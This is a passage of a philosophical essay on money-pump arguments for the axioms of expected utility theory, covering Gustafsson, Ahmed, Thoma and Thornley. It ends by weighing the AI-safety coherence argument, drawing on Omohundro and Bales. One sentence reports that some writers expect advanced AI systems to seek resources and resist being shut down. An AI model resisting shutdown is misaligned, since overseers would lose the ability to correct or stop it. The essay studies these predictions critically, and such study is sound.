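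This is a good account of the mother, but it shows that Gustafsson has no general objection to caring about the past. The toss is over when she hands out the treat, and she may still care about it. He objects to particular concerns, such as keeping to a plan for its own sake. Many decision theorists think their theory should not limit what people care about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that he departs from this view. He is right that some limits are necessary, since otherwise the axioms would forbid nothing. But that doesn't establish that the limits should allow a concern for fairness and rule out a dislike of being exploited.

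### Self-regulation

Arif Ahmed's rule of self-regulation, proposed in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016), does not require an agent to keep to a plan. As Gustafsson states it, an agent should avoid, where possible, any option that may rationally lead to a result they would reject in a direct choice among all available plans. At node 1, the candidate's plans lead to A, A−, B or C. In a direct choice, they would reject only A−, which A covers. Paying leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so they refuse, accept B at node 2 and keep their $20.

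Self-regulation is compatible with Decision-Tree Separability because the candidate considers only plans that are still available. It also matches the proof on what the candidate would do at nodes 2 and 3, and differs only on node 1.

Gustafsson's main reply is that the proof by contradiction still applies, so refusing to pay is irrational. Ahmed answers that even an irrational self-regulator avoids exploitation, but Gustafsson thinks this has no bearing on whether the preferences are rational. Ahmed also suggests that, given what the candidate will do later, they should choose a result they would pick from the full list of plans. Gustafsson objects that this assumes self-regulation from the start. He is right, but the proof relies on the opposite assumption, that the preference for A− over B settles the choice at node 1, so neither side can persuade the other without a further argument.

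Gustafsson describes a second pump in which self-regulation gives no protection. Suppose a draw will give the candidate contract A, B or C, with a one-third chance of each. Before the draw, the dean promises to make no more offers if the candidate pays $1. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to swap whichever contract they draw for another for $2.

| Contract drawn | Offer | Result of accepting |
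|---|---|---|
| A | C for A | C, less $2 |
| B | A for B | A, less $2 |
| C | B for C | B, less $2 |

The sums are too small to reverse any preference, so the candidate would accept every swap. Refusing to pay $1 therefore leads to a one-third chance of each contract, less $2, while paying leads to the same chances, less $1. The candidate would reject both results in a direct choice among all plans, because refusing every offer gives the same chances for free. But self-regulation requires them to avoid such results only where possible, and here both options lead to such a result. They prefer losing $1 to losing $2, so they pay. Like the Upfront Money Pump, this pump is BI-terminating.

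The second pump assumes that the candidate prefers one lottery to another if it offers the same chances of the same contracts with more money. This is hard to deny, but cyclic preferences give the candidate a reason to deny it. For each contract they might draw, they can compare keeping it with swapping it. They prefer C less $2 to A, A less $2 to B, and B less $2 to C. Whichever contract they draw, they prefer to swap, so it seems they should prefer the lottery that costs them $2.

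Gustafsson points out in a footnote that these two ways of comparing lotteries contradict each other for anyone with such preferences, even if no exploiter appears. Anyone defending Ahmed must therefore give up one. If they keep the draw-by-draw comparison, they can turn down the $1 offer and pay $2 after the draw for a contract they prefer to the one they drew. But a serious drawback of keeping the cycle this way is that they must accept that they prefer a lottery to an otherwise identical one that leaves them $2 richer in every case.

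### Two standards of rationality

Johanna Thoma raised a different objection in 2020. Backward induction makes sense if rational people do as well as they can by their preferences among the prospects still open to them. The economist Peter Hammond combined it with the requirement that people follow a plan only if they would choose its prospect in a direct choice among all the plans available at the start. This second requirement makes sense if people should do well by their preferences among the prospects open at the start. Thoma argues that neither standard supports both requirements, so anyone who uses both in one argument is switching between standards.

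Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability is weaker than Hammond's requirement, since it forbids only paying for what one could have kept for free. He also asks why rational people shouldn't meet both standards. Thoma replies that the two conflict for people with certain attitudes to risk, who would have to compromise between them but need not change their preferences. For Gustafsson, this conflict is exactly what the argument is meant to reveal. The standards never conflict for people who satisfy Expected Utility Theory, so if someone's preferences force them to violate one, the preferences are at fault.

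Whether he is right depends on what kind of standards these are. If they describe what would serve a person's aims, Thoma can treat their conflict like that of someone who wants both a demanding career and long evenings with their children, which nobody thinks is irrational. If each standard is a strict requirement of rationality, no compromise is good enough.

Thoma's 2020 argument was about risk, and it is a weaker defence of cyclic preferences. She allows that if only final outcomes matter, a person may sometimes go against their own preference between two gambles to avoid a sure loss, since reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept. This doesn't help the candidate, because the three contracts are certain outcomes. If they refuse C at node 3, they get a result they like less, with no difference in risk to justify it. To defend that refusal, they need the bolder claim in Thoma's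 2024 paper, that the rationality of a whole series of choices can be judged by all of a person's preferences together. The main objection to that claim is that it seems odd to turn down C when only A and C are left and the candidate prefers C.

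## What the argument shows about AI systems and utility functions

Writers on AI safety use money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. In their coherence argument, they claim that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies, which leave them worse off in some respect they care about and better off in none. They also claim that sufficiently advanced systems will avoid such strategies, and conclude that these systems will act as if they maximise expected utility. Many of these writers add that such a system would probably seek resources and resist being shut down.

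Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the coherence argument in 2007, presenting John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theorem as a consequence of having no vulnerabilities. The theorem states that an agent's preferences fit Expected Utility Theory if and only if they satisfy four axioms: Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. It doesn't mention vulnerabilities, so the coherence argument needs a money pump, or something similar, for each axiom. The Upfront Money Pump supports Acyclicity, which is weaker than Transitivity. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that Omohundro had ignored Completeness and so mistaken acyclicity for transitivity.

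*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) divides the coherence argument into three premises: that agents who violate any of the axioms are exploitable, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and that knowing a system acts as an expected-utility maximiser helps us predict what it will do. Bales rejects all three as they stand.

### From acyclicity to a utility function

If an agent's strict preferences over a finite set of options contain no cycle, we can construct a utility function of a sort for the agent. At least one option is not preferred to any other, since otherwise a chain of preferences would eventually return to an earlier option. We assign that option the number 1 and remove it, then assign 2 to such an option among the rest, and continue until every option has a number. If the agent prefers X to Y, X cannot be numbered while Y remains, so the resulting function u satisfies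 u(X) > u(Y) whenever X ≻ Y.

Preferences can be acyclic even when no utility function represents them. Suppose a candidate prefers the full professorship (A) to the associate one (B), and B to the assistant one (C), but has a preferential gap between A and C. Adding a few dollars to either option would break indifference, but it wouldn't close this gap. These preferences are acyclic but not transitive. A utility function that represented them would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C), and therefore u(A) > u(C), although the candidate doesn't prefer A to C.

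Expected Utility Theory requires much more. X must be at least as preferred as Y if and only if Σ p_X(o)u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)u(o), where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o under X, and the sums run over all outcomes. The numbers constructed above don't provide such a u, because only their order matters. Giving C, B and A the values 1, 2 and 3 works as well as giving them 1, 2 and 100. A coin toss between A and C has the same expected value as B on the first scale, but about 25 times the value of B on the second. Acyclicity gives no reason to choose one scale over the other.

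### The order of the proofs

In Gustafsson's book, the later arguments rely on the axioms already established.

| Axiom | What it requires | Other axioms the argument uses |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, at least one is at least as preferred as the other | None |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z | Completeness |
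| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then a chance of X (and otherwise Z) ≻ the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z) | Completeness, Transitivity |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, the agent prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and Y to some other such lottery | All three |

Mongin (2012) observes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump covers only cyclic strict preferences, not other failures of transitivity. For example, someone who cares only about the taste of their coffee has no cycle of strict preferences to exploit if they are indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefer three to one.

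One way Gustafsson extends the argument to such people is by turning their preferences into a cycle over gambles. Suppose they prefer A to B, and find B at least as preferable as C and C at least as preferable as A. In the coffee case, A is three lumps of sugar, B is one and C is two. Suppose also that exactly one of three events will occur, each with positive probability.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
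|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

G₁ gives a better result than G₂ in the first event and a result at least as preferred in the other two. If the agent prefers G₁ to G₂ for this reason, then by the same reasoning they prefer G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁. These preferences are cyclic, so the Upfront Money Pump works on the three gambles. But this argument doesn't apply to the candidate with a gap between A and C, because it requires C to be at least as preferred as A. Gustafsson needs Completeness to rule out that candidate's preferences.

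Part of Independence can be defended without assuming Completeness. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a lottery between B and C to the same lottery with A in place of B. The agent holds the B-or-C lottery, and an exploiter asks for a small fee to make no further offers. If the agent refuses and wins B, the exploiter will offer A in exchange, and the agent will accept. Refusing therefore amounts to taking the A-or-C lottery. The agent likes that less than the B-or-C lottery minus the fee, so they pay, although they could have refused both offers and kept their lottery for free. This pump rules out reversing a preference when the options become parts of a lottery. An agent with incomplete preferences could still prefer A to B and have no preference between the two lotteries.

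Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for Continuity. Someone may prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refuse to run any risk of death for the second bar. Such a person would pay the same fixed sum to remove a risk of death whether it was one in ten or one in a billion. An exploiter is almost certain to profit from this but might not. An ordinary money pump cannot establish Continuity, because some preferences violate it, satisfy the other three axioms and never lead to a sure loss. For example, an agent could compare prospects first by the chance of the worst outcome and consider better outcomes only to break ties.

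Bales doubts that AI systems would avoid this kind of loss. A system that assigns infinite disvalue to infinitely many people suffering might sensibly accept a finite loss to reduce the risk, however small. A failure of Continuity is less serious for the coherence argument than a failure of Completeness, because mathematicians have models that drop Continuity, and someone modelling an AI system could also assume Continuity as a simplification. Without Completeness, the book's arguments for Transitivity and the full Independence axiom fail too.

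### Agents with preferential gaps

A simple pump for Completeness lets someone with a gap between A and B swap A for B, then B for A−. They may accept both trades, but they aren't rationally required to accept either. To force a payment, Gustafsson adds a rule of caution, under which it is irrational to refuse an offer if refusing may lead to something the agent likes less than what is on offer and cannot lead to anything they like more. He then presents a series of four offers to an agent who starts with A. Accepting any offer ends the series, and the gap between A and B remains despite all the payments in the table.

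| Node | Accepting gives | Refusing may lead to | Rational choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B, less $20 | A | Either |
| 3 | B | A, or B less $20 | Accept |
| 2 | A, less $40 | B | Either |
| 1 | A, less $20 | A less $40, or B | Accept |

The agent pays $20 at the start to avoid the risk of paying $40, although they could have kept A for free by refusing every time.

Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. An agent with this policy who reaches node 4 has turned down B, so they won't take B less $20. At node 2 they won't pay $40 to keep A, because they have already refused to pay $20. Refusing at node 1 can therefore lead only to A or B. They like neither of these less than A minus $20, so they have no reason to pay, and they never act against a preference.

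Gustafsson considers a similar idea, that people keep to a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. He accepts that this would block his argument if rationality required it, but he denies that it does. At node 4, B is no longer available at its original price and the agent has no preference between the two remaining options, so it is hard to see why taking either would be irrational. This is a reasonable reply about what rationality requires, but it isn't enough to predict how AI systems will behave, because a system can follow Thornley's policy whether or not rationality requires it, and its developers could train it to do so.

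The policy also works against the Upfront Money Pump. The candidate with cyclic preferences refuses to pay $20 for A. They can't then take B at node 2, since they prefer A− to B. At node 3 they can't take C, since they have turned down B and prefer B to C. They keep A and their money, but they have to choose A over C even though they prefer C. A candidate with a gap between A and C would make the same three refusals without going against any preference.

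Thornley has a general proof that the policy never makes agents with gaps choose against their preferences, if they know the offers in advance, reason backwards and have transitive strict preferences. Suppose the policy forbids an option Y because the agent turned down a better option X, and the only alternative, Z, is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. The agent could have foreseen that turning down X would lead only to something worse, so it would have taken X. The proof fails for cyclic preferences, because C can be worse than B, and B worse than A, while C is better than A.

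One commenter on Thornley's objection proposed to prove Transitivity by charging a cyclic agent a penny for each trade. The commenter also proposed to exploit gaps in an agent's preferences by swapping its goods in whichever direction suited the exploiter. Thornley replied that the first pump establishes only Acyclicity and that an agent following his policy avoids the second. Another commenter suggested an agent who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. This agent would pay a dollar to move from C to B and another to move to A, then accept a dollar to return to C. The agent could escape this series by looking ahead and stopping at B, but Gustafsson's cycle of gambles shows how to pump an agent with such preferences even if it looks ahead.

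Gaps are harder to exploit. Suppose an agent can choose between A and C, where they have a gap, and anyone who takes C is then offered two upgrades at a penny each, first to B and then to A. An agent who accepts both has paid two cents for something they could have had for free. Thornley answered that an agent who foresees the upgrades would take A at once, but they could also take C and keep it. They know that accepting B would lead them to buy A, so the first upgrade is in effect a choice between C and A less two cents, and they have no preference between those. Thornley later became less sure that AI systems would know every offer in advance, and without that knowledge an agent might pay for both upgrades.

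The gaps matter more for prediction the longer they affect the agent's choices. An agent that never chooses anything worse than what it has refused gradually begins to behave as if its preferences were complete. According to Thornley, this happens only once the agent has turned down, for every pair of options with a gap, something it prefers to one of them. With many gaps, that could take a very long time, and until then the agent could behave quite unlike an expected-utility maximiser. Bales suspects that the pump for Completeness succeeds for the purpose of modelling AI, but does not develop the point.

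### From a rational requirement to a prediction

Even a perfect argument for all four axioms would not establish how AI systems will behave. Gustafsson counts a set of preferences as irrational if it could lead to even one conflict with rationality, however unlikely, but developers have little reason to spend effort preventing a loss that is merely possible.

The case for predicting that AI systems will be coherent rests on the pressure to make them capable. Developers improve them, weaker ones lose out in the market, and AI helps improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this pressure should make systems less exploitable. Bales agrees that it has some effect but doubts that it would remove every weakness. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. This comparison is only suggestive, since a board may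 keep voting because its members want a say, and that reason might not apply to a single AI system.

Bales's stronger point is that protection against money pumps may not be worth much. An exploiter has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and control the goods involved. Someone who can't supply a rare mineral, for example, can't exploit a preference cycle that involves it. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't stop someone from profiting from an AI system by lying to it, threatening it or using better information about the stock market.

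However, an agent can suffer these losses without an exploiter. It might wear itself out walking between three things if it always prefers to be near one of the others. Bales accepts that external events can lead an agent into bad series of choices, but thinks this gives the agent reason to protect itself only against the series likely to arise naturally.

Protecting a system against money pumps by removing cycles from its preferences also takes effort that could have gone into making it better at something else. Acting exactly as an expected-utility maximiser is computationally intractable in a sufficiently detailed model of the world. Approximations may be good enough, but they still take computing power.

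Bales adds a third drawback, for an AI system that trains its own successor. Suppose the first system has the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and gives its successor a preference for A over C instead. The successor will pay to swap C for A, which the first system regards as paying to make things worse. Whether this drawback arises depends on which axiom the successor has to satisfy. If the successor keeps A ≻ B and B ≻ C, Transitivity requires it to prefer A to C. Acyclicity would allow the first system to leave its successor with a gap between A and C, so that the successor has no cycle and no reason to pay for the swap.

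Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete protection probably outweigh the benefits. Pressure for competence should still tend to push AI systems towards behaving like agents that can't be exploited, most strongly in situations that they meet often and where someone is likely to exploit them. This forecast is plausible, but it is compatible with a system keeping cyclic preferences among options that nobody ever offers it.

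### States, histories and observed cycles

An agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A, paying for each swap, may simply like making the round trip rather than have cyclic preferences. If its preferences are over whole histories of the world, including what it did and when, it can rank the history with the round trip above the one without it, and its payments buy something it wants. Bales points out that any behaviour fits expected-utility maximisation for some choice of utilities and probabilities. So we can't predict what a system will do from knowing only that it maximises expected utility.

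An agent with preferences over histories can still be money-pumped. Suppose a man likes red shirts on weekdays and green ones at weekends, and pays a dollar to swap every Saturday and Monday. His preferences aren't cyclic, because he wants different things on different days. But suppose that, for next Monday alone, he prefers red to green, green to yellow and yellow to red, and he holds a ticket for a red shirt that day. Someone could ask him for a dollar to keep the ticket, then offer to swap it for a green one if he refuses, and for a yellow one if he refuses again. If he cares only about his money and the colour he wears, he pays the dollar for a ticket he already had.

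The pump therefore works only if the agent's preferences ignore most of the history, including the trades themselves. For people, Gustafsson ensures this by limiting what a rational person can care about. Those limits don't help predict what an AI system will do, because its training may have led it to care about things they exclude. A trading system might want profits and also want never to have broken a promise. It would then treat the same holdings as a different outcome if it had broken a promise to get them. Predicting its behaviour requires some knowledge of its goals, whether or not its preferences satisfy the axioms.

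The same difficulty affects attempts to find cycles by experiment. In separate conversations, a language model might usually choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, even if its preferences are not cyclic in any one conversation. If its ranking changes between conversations, its most frequent answers can form a cycle, as majority votes can.

To turn such a cycle into a money pump, the researcher would have to make the offers within one conversation, announce them all at the start and charge something the model would prefer not to lose. The model's preferences would have to stay fixed, and it would have to prefer A at that price to B. It would also have to reason backwards from the last offer, since the Upfront Money Pump works only on agents who look ahead.
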